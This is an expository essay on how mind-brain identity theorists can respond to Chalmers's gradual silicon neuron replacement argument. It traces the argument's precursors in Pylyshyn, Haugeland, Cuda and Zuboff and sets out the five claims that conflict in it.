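# How mind-brain identity theorists answer the gradual silicon neuron replacement argument

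## What does the mind-brain identity theory say about a brain made of chips?

The gradual neuron replacement argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces one neuron in a living person's brain with a silicon chip that responds to the neighbouring cells just as the neuron did. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one, until the brain is made entirely of chips. Because every chip does the job of the cell it replaced, the person walks, talks and complains of headaches exactly as before. The question is whether the person still has headaches.

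The philosopher David Chalmers argued in the 1990s that a brain whose neurons were gradually replaced with silicon chips would still be conscious. Otherwise, experience would either fade during the replacement or stop suddenly with a single chip, and he found both too implausible to accept. His conclusion seems to be a problem for the mind-brain identity theory, which holds that a headache is a process in the brain. How serious the problem is depends on which feature of the brain the theory identifies with the headache.

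### Pain as a brain process

The version at issue is type identity theory, which holds that each kind of experience is identical to a kind of physical state, in humans a kind of brain state. The standard example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a class of nerve fibre. Gozzano (2022) explains in *Blocking Kripke's Argument Against the Type-Identity Theory of Mind* that "C-fibre firing" is only a placeholder for whatever the best neurological theory associates with feeling pain.

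The modern theory goes back to the 1950s, when U. T. Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* compared consciousness with lightning. A flash of lightning is nothing but a motion of electric charges, though people never see the charges, however closely they look. Place argued that we treat two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific account directly explains what the ordinary observer reports. Moving charges explain why someone sees a flash. Regular correlation alone is not enough, since the tides vary with the phases of the moon and nobody concludes that they are the moon's phases. For consciousness, then, scientists would have to explain what people report about their experiences by what goes on in their brains.

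J. J. C. Smart, a philosopher at Adelaide whom Place had converted, put the claim more bluntly. In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) said that he meant strict identity, the relation that 7 bears to the smallest prime number greater than 5. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not the burglar with himself, and Smart thought that calling sensations mere correlates of brain processes already conceded that they were something extra. He rejected anything extra because it would require basic laws of nature tying simple feelings to arrangements of billions of neurons, and no known law looks like that. He was not making a claim about the meaning of words. A peasant who knows nothing of neurons can report an ache, just as he can report lightning while knowing nothing of electricity.

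Both men took the identity to be contingent, meaning that it is true but might not have been. They thought so because people had to discover it, and philosophers of the time assumed that any necessary truth could be known without investigation. In the early 1970s, Saul Kripke argued that some necessary truths have to be discovered. In one of his examples, chemists had to discover that water is H2O, but if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else, because a thing cannot be distinct from itself. In *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, a defence of the theory written for the fiftieth anniversary of Smart's paper, Polger accepts that if sensations are brain processes, they are necessarily so, even though we could learn this only from experience.

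This matters for chips because "possible" can mean several things. A thing is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it. It is metaphysically possible if it could have existed or happened at all, even under different laws. Perhaps the laws could have permitted signals faster than light, but no change in the laws would yield water without hydrogen, only some other liquid that looks and tastes like water. A still wider kind of possibility requires only that a description not contradict itself. "Water without hydrogen" meets that requirement, and for most of history nobody could have known that nothing fitted the description.

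Papineau (2003), in *Reply to Kirk and Melnyk*, uses this gap to deal with zombies, imaginary beings that share all our physical properties but feel nothing. He allows that we can conceive of zombies without confusing our concepts. But if pains are material states, zombies are impossible, just as Cicero could not have failed to be Tully. Papineau adds that materialists, himself included, still feel that zombies are possible, and he takes this as a sign that at some level they do not quite believe their own theory.

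### Functionalism and the octopus

Smart's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, distinguishes two theories using a telegram that reads "love and love and love", which contains two words if one counts types and five if one counts tokens. According to token identity theory, each particular pain is some particular physical event. My headache could therefore be an event in neurons and somebody else's an event in silicon, so the silicon replacement argument is not a problem for someone who holds only the token theory. Type identity theory says that pain, as a kind, is a kind of physical event, so a brain made of chips is a possible counterexample to it.

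The main rival to identity theory is functionalism, the view that what makes a state mental is its causal role, whatever it is made of. Smart illustrates this with an engineer's block diagram, in which a box marked "amplifier" is correct whether a valve or a transistor does the amplifying. Hilary Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* gave functionalism its best-known early form. It describes an organism by a table that lists, for each combination of an internal state and a set of sensory inputs, how probable each next state and each movement is. The table defines internal states only by their relations to inputs, movements and one another. Putnam's hypothesis is that being in pain is having a suitable organization of this kind and receiving certain inputs, roughly those that normally signal damage to the body and that the organism strongly prefers to avoid. He pointed out that even a body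 plus a soul could satisfy this hypothesis, because it doesn't specify what the organism is made of.

A system's functional organization is the pattern of causal dependence among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. A functional isomorph of a person is a system that has the same functional organization, specified in enough detail to determine behaviour, and is in corresponding states. The patient whose neurons have all been replaced with chips is meant to be a functional isomorph of the original patient.

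Putnam's case against the brain-state theory began with the fact that mammals and reptiles feel pain, as octopuses, he thought, certainly do. An identity theorist must therefore find one physical-chemical state that occurs in all their brains when they are in pain, and that could not occur in the brain of any creature unable to feel it. Any extraterrestrial that can feel pain would have to share that state too. Putnam granted that this was possible, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cell, and ended up almost the same. But the identity theorist needs a shared physical state for every psychological state, and the theory would be false if even one, such as hunger, lacked it. Putnam also saw little merit in saving the theory by counting "the octopus state or the mammal state" as one physical state.

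Multiple realizability is the claim that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different kinds of system. Polger reports that within a decade of Smart's paper most philosophers regarded the identity theory as a dead end, mainly because of this claim. The idea extended easily to silicon, since if a mental state can occur in octopus nerves, it might also occur in circuits.

Later identity theorists have judged the evidence for multiple realization to be weaker than it first seemed. Polger argues that Putnam needed to show both that octopuses and people have exactly the same kind of pain and that the processes behind it belong to different neurobiological kinds, and that he showed neither. The obvious differences between octopuses and people do not establish the second point, since both have hearts despite those differences. Even where brains do vary, as when one region takes over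 the work of another, the variants may still fall under a broader neural kind. According to Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, type physicalism (another name for the type identity theory) implies a one-to-one relation between kinds of experience and kinds of brain state, multiple realization would make it one-to-many, and the question is still open.

Identity theorists cannot answer Chalmers's chip replacement argument simply by repeating what they say about octopuses. Polger objects that, without actual cases that would count against the theory, critics have no good reason to believe that the laws of nature permit them. Chalmers offered such a reason, and if his argument works, it doesn't depend on any biological discovery. He asked readers to start with a brain whose experiences nobody doubts and to imagine changing it in steps so small that it seems absurd for those experiences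 to disappear along the way.

### What the chips certainly keep

Nobody in this dispute denies that the patient can still do everything they could do before, since Chalmers stipulates this by making the patient an isomorph. So it helps to have separate words for what the stipulation settles and what it leaves open.

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Its felt qualities, such as how red looks or how a headache feels, are called qualia. Cognitive access means that a state's content is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. When a man with a headache says his head hurts, works out that he skipped lunch and reaches for the aspirin, he shows cognitive access to his state, while the pain he feels is phenomenal.

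Smart gives an everyday example in which access and experience seem to separate. While cycling to his university, he suddenly realises that he has crossed a narrow bridge, followed a twisty path for half a mile and avoided oncoming traffic, with no memory of any of it. He was using information about the road to steer, but it is much less clear whether he experienced any of it. This is an imperfect example of access without experience, because he could not report the bridge afterwards either, and he may have had an experience and forgotten it. It does show that the concepts of access and experience differ, even if one never occurs without the other.

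A chip system that is a functional isomorph keeps all of its owner's cognitive access, and it may keep much more of the mind, even according to the identity theory's founders. Place thought that believing, knowing and intending were largely matters of how a person is disposed to behave. He reserved the identity theory for what he called an intractable residue of sensations, mental images, and the way things look and feel. Because the patient's dispositions have not changed, on Place's account the chip brain would presumably believe and intend what the old one did, and only the residue would be in doubt.

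### Which property is the headache?

If having a headache is having a property of neural tissue that chips lack, such as a particular way in which cells exchange ions and chemical transmitters, then the chip system necessarily has no headache, just as a liquid without hydrogen is necessarily not water. If the property is instead more abstract, such as a pattern of activity that any parts doing the neurons' work would repeat, then the chips have it, the headache survives the operation, and the identity theorist does not disagree with Chalmers.

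If chips lack the physical property that an identity theorist identifies with a kind of experience, the patient lacks that kind of experience. The patient might still feel something, because silicon might have physical properties that are experiences of another kind, unlike anything a human being has felt. To conclude that the patient feels nothing, an identity theorist has to add that all experience is neural. But even the weaker result contradicts Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, the principle that functional isomorphs of a conscious system have exactly the same experiences. He claims that this holds under the laws of our world, and he accepts that a chip system without experience involves no contradiction. An identity theorist who holds that headaches are states of living cells makes a stronger kind of claim, that no possible chip system has a headache. If the laws of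 nature allow chips to duplicate what neurons do, the two claims cannot both be true.

Smart said in 1959 that the difference between the brain processes that are experiences and those that are not was unknown. He guessed that an experience might be an active "matching response", an idea from D. M. MacKay's information-flow model of human behaviour. It seems a circuit could produce such a response. Half a century later, Polger says that identity theorists take no stand on the nature of brain processes. They identify sensations with processes in the brain, not with the molecular events inside those processes, and he accepts that one kind of sensation can have many different constitutions at the smaller scale. He does not say how different the constitutions may be before the process stops being a brain process.

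Smart's later encyclopedia entry uses box hedges clipped into peacocks to show that whether two things are alike depends on how abstractly one describes them. The peacocks all have the same shape, but no two have the same arrangement of twigs. Smart expected his toothache to resemble his wife's closely and his cat's somewhat. He was not confident that it would resemble an extraterrestrial's, though he thought there might be some similarity of wave form. A wave form is a physical feature, not a causal role. It is a good test case because chips that pass on the right signals might or might not reproduce it, depending on how the engineers built them.

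An identity theorist who wants to accommodate Chalmers's argument could define brain states purely by their causal organization, but the theory would then be functionalism under another name. Putnam had already objected that if "brain state" can cover states that are not physical-chemical, the theory is empty until somebody says what else it covers. Philosophers such as David Lewis face a similar problem. Lewis held that a state is pain because of its causal role, and that physical science tells us which state plays that role. The state is neural in human beings, but an electronic state that played the same role in a chip brain would also be pain. Place's own test also seems to cause trouble for the identity theorist, since activity in the chips would explain the patient's reports just as well as activity in the neurons once did.

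Identifying pain with something specifically neural avoids that drawback but conflicts with Chalmers's argument. Papineau's example of what pain might be, the activity of neurons specific to painful stimuli, seems specifically neural, but it is only an example. He groups his general position with that of Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin, and Polger cites Hill and McLaughlin's joint reply to Chalmers as a defence of physicalism. These writers all believe that such identities are discoveries about the world that we could not make just by reflecting on concepts, a belief compatible with either answer about silicon.

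Block and John Searle are often counted on the same side. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argued that functionalism has the same faults that functionalists find in physicalism. In later work he has defended a biological approach to consciousness, on which the physical mechanism may matter as well as the role it plays. Searle held that consciousness is a biological feature caused by the specific causal powers of brains, a view he called biological naturalism. He agreed with the more biological identity theorists that copying the brain's organization does not by itself guarantee experience. But he denied that consciousness is identical to brain processes, because he thought they cause it and nothing causes itself. He did not rule out silicon in advance, because he thought experiments would have to settle whether another material has the brain's causal powers.

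## Where did the neuron replacement scenario come from?

According to *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Chalmers drew the neuron replacement scenario from earlier thought experiments by Zenon Pylyshyn, Steven Savitt and Tom Cuda. All three were arguing with Searle, and the scenario was first used to criticize what he meant by the causal powers of brains and only later applied to experience.

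### Pylyshyn's chips

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked the idea that a computer running the right program literally understands things. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, some of the symbols form a story and others form questions about it, and people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He has everything a program could give a computer, but he still doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for intentionality, the property a thought has of being about something, such as hamburgers.

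Searle held that brains have the causal power to produce intentionality, and that anything else that produces it must have powers equal to the brain's. He did not say what those powers were. In reply to his critics, he admitted that he didn't know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and that apparently nobody else did either.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Searle's article with comments from other researchers. In one of these, *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, Pylyshyn (1980) pointed out that Searle's view allows functionally identical systems to differ in their causal powers. He took Searle to mean that intentionality depends on specific materials, so that a system made of anything much different from protoplasm would be very unlikely to have it. On this view, he wrote, if more and more of your brain cells were replaced by chips with the same input-output functions, you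 would in all likelihood keep talking exactly as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Listeners would still hear words, but to you they would be noises that the circuits caused you to make.

Pylyshyn did not believe any of this. He was trying to refute a view by drawing an unbelievable conclusion from it, a method called reductio ad absurdum. The conclusion is also only about meaning, and his patient even seems to keep his experience, since there is still someone to whom the words are mere noises.

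In this form the scenario poses little threat to the identity theory. Place could have counted meaning among the dispositions, along with belief and intention. He could then have agreed with Pylyshyn that chips would preserve meaning and still doubted that they would preserve the experience of seeing red. Searle could less easily separate meaning from conscious experience, because he had written in 1979 that he believed only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional ones, though he did not know how to demonstrate it.

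Pylyshyn also objected to Searle's analogy with milk. Searle had asked why anyone should be surprised that intentionality depends on biology, when everyone accepts that only certain systems can produce milk. Pylyshyn answered that milk is a substance defined by its physical and chemical properties, and asked whether Searle expected to test for thoughts by titrating brain tissue. He also challenged Searle to name the level that matters, from cell assemblies down to elementary particles, and claimed that the wrong kind of stuff could simulate any of them perfectly well.

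Searle replied that intentional states are states, processes and events, and that he had never thought of them as a fluid. He did not rule out silicon in advance, so he could accept that Pylyshyn's patient might go on meaning things if the chips turned out to have the right causal powers. The reductio works better against someone who already holds that only protoplasm can support meaning. An identity theorist who holds that headaches are states of living cells has a similar commitment about headaches, so later writers could turn the scenario against the identity theory by asking about experience instead of meaning.

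### Haugeland's demon

John Haugeland, another of the 1980 commentators, came up with a case that Searle called genuinely original. In Searle's summary, a thin coating covers the neurons of a woman who speaks Chinese and prevents them from firing. A creature called "Searle's demon" stimulates the neurons as if the firing had taken place. Haugeland argued that the woman still understands Chinese, although none of her neurons has the right causal powers any more. The demon has those powers but understands only English.

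The case is awkward for Searle because it seems to separate causal powers from understanding. Searle accepted the story up to its last step, but he denied that the neurons had lost their causal powers. He said they just needed some help from the demon.

He conceded that a person can understand Chinese while an outsider carries the signals between her brain cells, so the normal way one neuron affects the next is not essential to understanding. An identity theorist would have to decide whether to allow the same for pain. If pain depends only on which neurons are active and when, it continues while the demon carries the signals. If it also requires that neurons act on one another through their own chemical transmitters, the coating has already ended it, even though every cell is still in place and the woman still says that her head hurts.

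But Haugeland's demon leaves every neuron in place. Searle's critics had also raised the case of a program that imitates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes laid out like those neurons, and he thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Savitt's 1982 commentary, *Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator*, returned to the demon in connection with this case. The coated brain and the water pipes look like two ends of a range. Searle says there is understanding in the coated brain, where all the neurons remain and an outsider passes on their signals, but none in the pipes, where no neurons remain. One can imagine a long series of brains between them in which the outsider makes up for more and more missing neurons, and Searle's two verdicts imply that understanding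 is lost somewhere along that series.

### Fred loses his neurons

Cuda (1985) constructed a series of this kind in *Against Neural Chauvinism* and used it to raise a question about consciousness. The title refers to a charge that functionalists bring against physicalism. Block explains in *The China Brain*, an extract from *Troubles with Functionalism*, that they call physicalism chauvinist because it denies mental properties to systems that have them. They object, for instance, that identifying mental states with brain states unfairly excludes creatures that have minds but no brains.

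Cuda asks us to imagine a large pool of homunculi, tiny people who know a great deal about neurophysiology. Each has a device that can read and change the state of a neuron. A man called Fred agrees to a series of operations. In the first, surgeons remove a single neuron, and a homunculus uses his device to keep the remaining neurons in the states they would have been in if the missing one were still there. In later operations, surgeons remove more neurons one at a time, and homunculi make up for each loss.

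Cuda then pairs each reduced Fred with an intact Fred, who still has all his neurons, and asks whether the two are mentally equivalent, meaning roughly that they have the same mental states. Before the first operation, the two do not differ. If they are not equivalent by the end, when the reduced Fred has no neurons left, some Fred in the series must be the first to differ mentally from his intact counterpart, and he has only one neuron fewer than the Fred before him.

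It is hard to see what difference losing that one neuron could have made. The homunculi kept every other neuron in its usual state, so the rest of the brain was undisturbed. Fred also moved and spoke as usual, because his movements and speech depended on neurons that were behaving normally or on homunculi standing in for them. Cuda holds that equivalence never fails and that every Fred in the series is fully conscious.

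By the last operations, the homunculi have few neurons left to adjust. They must work out from one another what the missing cells would have done, and Fred's head ends up containing little besides homunculi coordinating with one another. Block had described something similar for the opposite purpose. He imagined a humanlike body with a head full of little men who carry out the functional organization of a mind, and he doubted that it would have any experiences. Cuda reaches much the same arrangement by small steps from a man who certainly has experiences, which makes it harder to deny that the resulting system has them too.

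Cuda limits the argument to physicalists who reject functionalism on the grounds that it attributes conscious states to things that don't have them, such as brain simulators made of water pipes. He has Searle in mind, but the description also fits identity theorists who think that a brain made of chips would feel nothing. It does not fit Lewis, whose theory already allows for pain in a chip brain. Cuda does not address dualist critics of functionalism, who could say that Fred's soul departs at the 40-billionth operation for nonphysical reasons. A physicalist has to explain any loss of consciousness by the physical difference between one Fred and the next, which is a single cell.

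No one supposes that a headache needs every neuron in the brain, so an identity theorist can agree that the early operations make no difference. If she thinks that pain is activity in a particular region, trouble begins only when the surgeons reach that region, which could happen early or late. If mental equivalence means having exactly the same mental states, the slightest dulling of a headache would end it, so the first failure in the series could be tiny. Cuda asks where equivalence fails, but the answer would not settle how much Fred has lost at that point, which matters a great deal to an identity theorist.

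### Zuboff's gadget in the visual cortex

In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff replaces larger pieces of brain. The text cites a paper he published in 1990, so this version of the argument is later than Cuda's. A gadget of wires and transistors replaces a chunk of your brain and, by stipulation, has exactly the same causal relations with the rest of the brain. The parts responsible for speech, movement and thought then receive the same input they would have received from the chunk, so you are certain to speak, act and think as you would have done. Zuboff argues that this certainty would be absurd if your experience might have changed, because you might then have said that things looked different. He concludes that the gadget preserves experience. He repeats the reasoning for other chunks until the whole brain consists of gadgets and its owner's experience is unaffected.

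His main example is the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that first processes signals from the eyes. Its left half handles the right side of the visual field. One night a mad surgeon replaces only this half with a gadget, without your knowledge, and the next day you read a page. If the gadget's materials affected experience, the words to the right of centre would look odd, or perhaps you would not experience them at all. Yet you would still act as if the two sides of the page looked the same, and think that they did.

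Zuboff uses the half-replacement to answer an old objection to functionalism. It seems possible that someone has always seen red things the way you see blue things, but learned to call them "red" like everyone else. If so, experience can vary while function stays the same. Zuboff replies that such a difference could seem to have no effect on function only if it covered all colours, remembered and imagined as well as seen. The gadget affects one side of vision and leaves memory alone, so any change it made would clash with the patient's memories and with the other side of the page, yet nothing in his thinking could reflect the clash.

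Zuboff uses this to argue against anyone who identifies experiences with the chemistry of the visual cortex. He supposes that seeing red is the presence of chemical x, that seeing blue is the presence of chemical y, and that the two chemicals could swap functions. They could then swap in only one half of the cortex. Red things on one side would look the way blue things looked on the other, and vice versa, yet the person would sincerely say that the colours matched. Zuboff considers it a contradiction that someone could say this on the basis of such an experience.

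An identity theorist can deny that the person says it on the basis of that experience. On her view, the process in an ordinary visual cortex is the experience, and it also sends impulses to the speech centre. The gadget sends the same impulses, so the person will say the same words whatever has happened to the experience. The person would still be badly mistaken about half of what they see, which is hard to believe but not contradictory. Zuboff needs the contradiction because he claims to know without investigation that function determines experience, and he says this would hold even if nothing like his gadget were possible. Chalmers makes the weaker claim that function and experience go together under the actual laws of nature.

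Zuboff also appeals to evolution. Natural selection acts on what the visual cortex does for the rest of the brain, so he would expect qualia to be disordered if they depended on chemical details that made no difference to function. But the details may be orderly because they make a difference in actual brains. His own example of retinene, the light-sensitive chemical in the eye, suggests this. Another light-sensitive process could have done the same job, and selection acted only on the job, but human eyes still contain retinene and not a mixture of substitutes. If seeing red were a chemical process, selection for what that process does could have kept it uniform in the same way. Zuboff could fairly ask whether the same chemistry also occurs when people remember and imagine red, and an identity theorist would need evidence that it does.

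Zuboff considers a possible counterexample from the neurologist Norman Geschwind, who wrote about people with damage between the visual cortex and the speech centre. Such a person may sincerely say that he is blind, or describe something quite different from what is in front of him, while using vision to move about and handle things. This sounds impossible too, yet it happens, so perhaps the gadget's strange results are also possible. Zuboff answers that the brain damage explains why the patient's speech and movement disagree. With the gadget, all the functions would agree with each other but not with the experience.

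In another paper, *Thoughts About a Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*, Zuboff calls the view he opposes "intrinsicism". He agrees with many of its physicalist supporters that the experience of seeing a red triangle is a bit of processing in the visual cortex. But he thinks the mental character of that processing comes entirely from its causal role, while they think its intrinsic nature matters.

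Zuboff came close to the case that Chalmers would make central, because his person whose visual cortex is half gadget is partway through the replacement. But he treated any change in that person's experience as absurd and did not work out in detail what such a life would be like. Pylyshyn had described the whole transition only with the word "eventually", and Cuda compared pairs of Freds to locate the first difference between them but did not say how large it was. Searle sketched the patient's experience from the inside in 1992, and Chalmers then built his argument around Joe, the subject halfway through. Before Chalmers, no one had described in detail someone with half his neurons left who says that he sees bright red, or worked out how wrong he would have to be if the chips had dulled it.

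## How does Chalmers's fading qualia argument work?

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argued that a brain's functional organization gives rise to its experiences. Other possible sources include the chemistry or quantum physics of its cells, but he argued that chemistry matters only so far as it helps to produce that organization. He left aside whether experience is nothing over and above a physical process or is merely connected to one by laws of nature, the question that divides physicalists from dualists.

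To specify a functional organization, one gives a number of components, the states each component can be in, and rules of dependence. The rules fix each component's next state, given the present states of all the components and the inputs to the system. If s_i(t) is the state of component i at time t, and x(t) is the input, each rule has the form

s_i(t+1) = f_i(s_1(t), ..., s_n(t), x(t)),

and similar rules fix the outputs. A physical system has the organization if it divides into parts whose states really do depend on one another in this way.

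The rules have to hold reliably, so one pattern of states must follow another every time, not just on some occasion. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers uses this requirement to answer the worry that a pail or the economy of Bolivia might have a person's functional organization by accident. A system with a billion parts, each with ten possible states, has 10 to the power of a billion overall states, and it needs a reliable rule for what follows each one. Such rules are extraordinarily unlikely to arise by chance.

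A brain has a functional organization at many levels. At a very coarse level, it is two hemispheres that affect each other, and a simple device could share that organization without behaving anything like a person. Chalmers therefore requires a level fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient. Isomorphs must also be in corresponding states, because otherwise his sleeping twin, who certainly does not share his experiences, might count against the principle of organizational invariance.

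Critics of the principle usually described an isomorph that seemed too strange to have experiences, such as the population of China organized like a brain. Chalmers thought such appeals to intuition could not settle the dispute. It is hard to believe that a billion people with radios could jointly feel a headache, but it would be just as hard to believe that a lump of grey matter could feel one if we did not already know that it happens. He used the replacement series to try to settle the dispute another way.

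### From one neuron to Robot

The argument is a reductio. Chalmers begins by supposing, contrary to his own view, that a system could have his functional organization but no experience because it is made of silicon chips instead of neurons. He calls this system Robot and imagines a series of systems that leads from himself to Robot in very small steps.

At the first step, a chip replaces one neuron. Transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that reach the chip into a digital signal. The chip computes a response, and effectors convert it into the electrical and chemical outputs that the neuron would have produced. The chip might simulate the processes inside a neuron or look up each response in a stored table. As long as it gives the right output for every input, the rest of the brain works as before.

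Next, another chip replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they no longer need transducers between them. As the block of chips grows, biochemistry remains only in the neurons outside it and at its edges. If glial cells, the brain's other main kind of cell, turn out to matter to how the brain works, chips replace them too. By the end no neurons remain, and the system is a copy of Robot, still connected to a body that it moves just as Chalmers would have.

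Chalmers sets the thought experiment at a basketball game. At the start of the series, he sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting, smells junk food and has a throbbing headache. Robot is in the same situation and behaves identically, but by hypothesis experiences nothing. The experience must therefore disappear somewhere along the series. It may dim step by step, which Chalmers calls fading qualia, or it may be rich at one step and absent at the next, which he calls suddenly disappearing qualia.

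Chalmers rejects the possibility that experience disappears suddenly during the replacement. If it did, a whole field of experience would depend on a single neuron, and swapping that neuron with its chip could make the experience blink on and off. It would be arbitrary whether this happened after half the neurons were replaced or three quarters. One could then replace the critical neuron's parts gradually, until the whole experience depended on a few molecules. Chalmers points out that in every known fundamental law, a quantity that depends on a continuously varying quantity also varies continuously. Small causes can have large effects, but the affected quantity still passes through the values in between.

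### Joe at the basketball game

The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers calls a system about halfway through the replacement Joe. Joe's experience has degraded a good deal but has not gone. He sees tepid pink where Chalmers saw bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels a mild twinge instead of the throbbing headache. Many shades of red that used to look different now look the same to him. Chalmers does not insist on these details, but he thinks that experiences must lose their brightness and finer distinctions some time before they vanish, because otherwise they would disappear suddenly.

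Because Joe is a functional isomorph of Chalmers, he says what Chalmers would say. He exclaims about the bright red uniforms, complains about the noise, and reports subtle differences between shades that he experiences as the same. If judging depends only on how a system functions, he also judges that he has the experiences he reports. Chalmers describes him as "utterly out of touch with his conscious experience".

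Joe would still be mistaken even if by "red experience" he now meant the pinkish kind that he actually has. Chalmers allows that this change of meaning might explain away part of the mistake. But Joe also says that he experiences two shades of red where he experiences only one, and changing what "red" refers to does not make that true.

Chalmers thinks it very implausible that anyone like Joe could exist. In every case we know of, a conscious being who is rational and paying attention can form roughly accurate judgements about its experience. Experience fades in ordinary life, as when people fall asleep, but their functioning changes with it, and a drowsy man does not believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog's colour experience is presumably poorer than ours, but dogs are also worse at telling colours apart, which Joe can still do perfectly well. Chalmers restricts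 the claim to subjects whose thinking is unimpaired, since some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind.

This is a generalization from experience, and all the evidence for it comes from brains made of neurons. Nobody has changed what a brain is made of while keeping its functional organization fixed. Chalmers is extending a regularity to a new kind of case, as scientists often do, but an identity theorist believes that the new case differs in the respect that matters, which is what the brain is made of.

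### Five claims that cannot all be true

The argument depends on a conflict between five claims. Chalmers does not list them this way, and he leaves the last largely unstated in this argument.

1. The laws of nature allow a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, along with the part-silicon isomorphs in between.
2. The silicon isomorph has no experience.
3. No single small replacement removes rich experience, or most of it.
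4. No rational, attentive subject is massively wrong about their own experience.
5. At every stage of the replacement, there is a definite fact about what the subject experiences.

Suppose the richness of an experience could be scored from 0 to 100. Chalmers starts at 100 and Robot scores 0. Every stage in between has a score, because there is always a definite fact about what the subject experiences. Suppose also that no single replacement lowers the score by more than 10 points. Then some stage must score between 45 and 55, because going from above 55 to below 45 in one step would take a drop of more than 10 points. The subject at that stage is Joe. He shares Chalmers's functional organization, so he judges that his experience is as rich as ever. He is therefore massively wrong about his own experience, even though he is as rational and attentive as Chalmers.

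Real experiences probably do not have a single score, but the argument requires only that the experience become much poorer before it disappears.

*Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (Speaks 2018), a handout for a philosophy course, puts the argument more briefly: if the laws of nature allow an isomorph without experience, they also allow fading qualia; they do not allow fading qualia, so they do not allow an isomorph without experience. This is a fair summary, but the first premise assumes that experience does not vanish at a single step and that there is always a definite fact about it, and critics have questioned both assumptions.

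Another worry is that the argument proves too much. Block described a machine that stores a suitable response to every possible series of inputs, and most people doubt that such a look-up table would be conscious, however well it behaved. If small steps lead from a person to Robot, perhaps small steps also lead from a person to the table. Chalmers replies that something can behave like him without judging as he does, as a perfect actor might, so the systems along the way need not be wrong about anything. He also sees no way to turn a brain into a look-up table by small steps without changing its behaviour. If the steps are large, a sudden loss of experience would be less surprising.

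### A law connecting organization and experience

Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility, and accepts that the idea of Joe involves no contradiction. Cuda, whose earlier thought experiment replaced Fred's neurons with homunculi, called descriptions of such deluded subjects senseless. He argued that if they made sense, it would also make sense to think that we are deluded in the same way. Chalmers answers that it does make sense to think this, but that he knows it is false in his own case because he has bright red experiences.

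Chalmers compares the scenario to Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which quantum mechanics seems to leave a cat neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. The thought experiment doesn't settle which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, but every interpretation has to account for it, and some do so more comfortably than others. Similarly, a critic can always accept that someone like Joe is possible, or that consciousness is lost suddenly. Chalmers thinks this is much less attractive than admitting that Robot is conscious, but he concedes in the book that it is "not obviously wrong".

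Chalmers calls his conclusion nonreductive functionalism. On this view, the right functional organization is enough for experience given the actual laws of nature, but experience may still be something other than that organization. The argument starts from the fact that a particular kind of brain has experiences, and doesn't show that it had to have them. At most, it shows that if one system with a certain organization has experiences, other systems with that organization do too. Chalmers notes that dualists and some physicalists could accept this. In the book, he takes the dualist position.

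On its own, the fading qualia argument supports the claim that Robot experiences something, but it does not establish organizational invariance, because Robot might still see blue where Chalmers sees red. The systems in between would then see intermediate colours, perhaps ones no human has ever seen. They would not be badly mistaken about their experiences, which could be as intense and as finely divided as they say. To rule this out, Chalmers added the dancing qualia argument, in which a switch alternates between a circuit of neurons and its silicon double.

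The case of Joe is therefore a problem for a type identity theorist only if she says that Robot feels nothing. She can avoid it by allowing that Robot has some other feeling in place of a headache, equally intense and distracting.

If Chalmers is right about organizational invariance as a whole, headaches are not states of neurons, even though he proposes invariance only as a law of nature and does not claim that a headache is a functional state. An identity has no exceptions under any laws, so if the actual laws permit even one headache in a silicon isomorph, the identity is false.

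Chalmers says in the book that his arguments could support reductive functionalism, which identifies experience with a functional state, against a view that equates consciousness with a biochemical property. The more closely an identity theorist ties experience to the chemistry of neurons, the more these arguments threaten her view.

It is also hard to see how neuroscience could help her. In the 1990s Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that consciousness goes with oscillations in the cortex at about 40 cycles per second. Chalmers points out that nobody has an instrument for detecting experience, so researchers have to rely on what people report and how they use information. They can link the oscillations to experience only by linking them to these functions of reporting and using information. Such results cannot show that the oscillations would produce experience without the functions,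 or that the functions would fail to produce it without the oscillations.

By the same reasoning, they cannot show that the functions are sufficient by themselves, so Chalmers appeals to simplicity. He thinks it is arbitrary to suppose that the right functions give rise to consciousness only in creatures with cells, just as it would be to suppose that they do so only in Australians. An identity theorist can reasonably reply that she is not adding a condition to a law that connects function with experience, because on her view a headache is a neural process and needs no law to connect it to itself. Smart had also appealed to simplicity, to avoid such laws. Chalmers rejects her view because he believes he has already shown that materialism is false, but a materialist need not grant him that. The argument about Joe is harder for the identity theorist to answer because it does not assume that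 materialism is false.

### Which claim can an identity theorist give up?

Rejecting any one of the five claims removes the conflict. Chalmers rejects the claim that the silicon isomorph has no experience. Lewis could do the same, and so could anyone who identifies experience with a pattern of activity that chips can reproduce. An identity theorist who thinks only neural tissue can have experiences must reject one of the other four claims.

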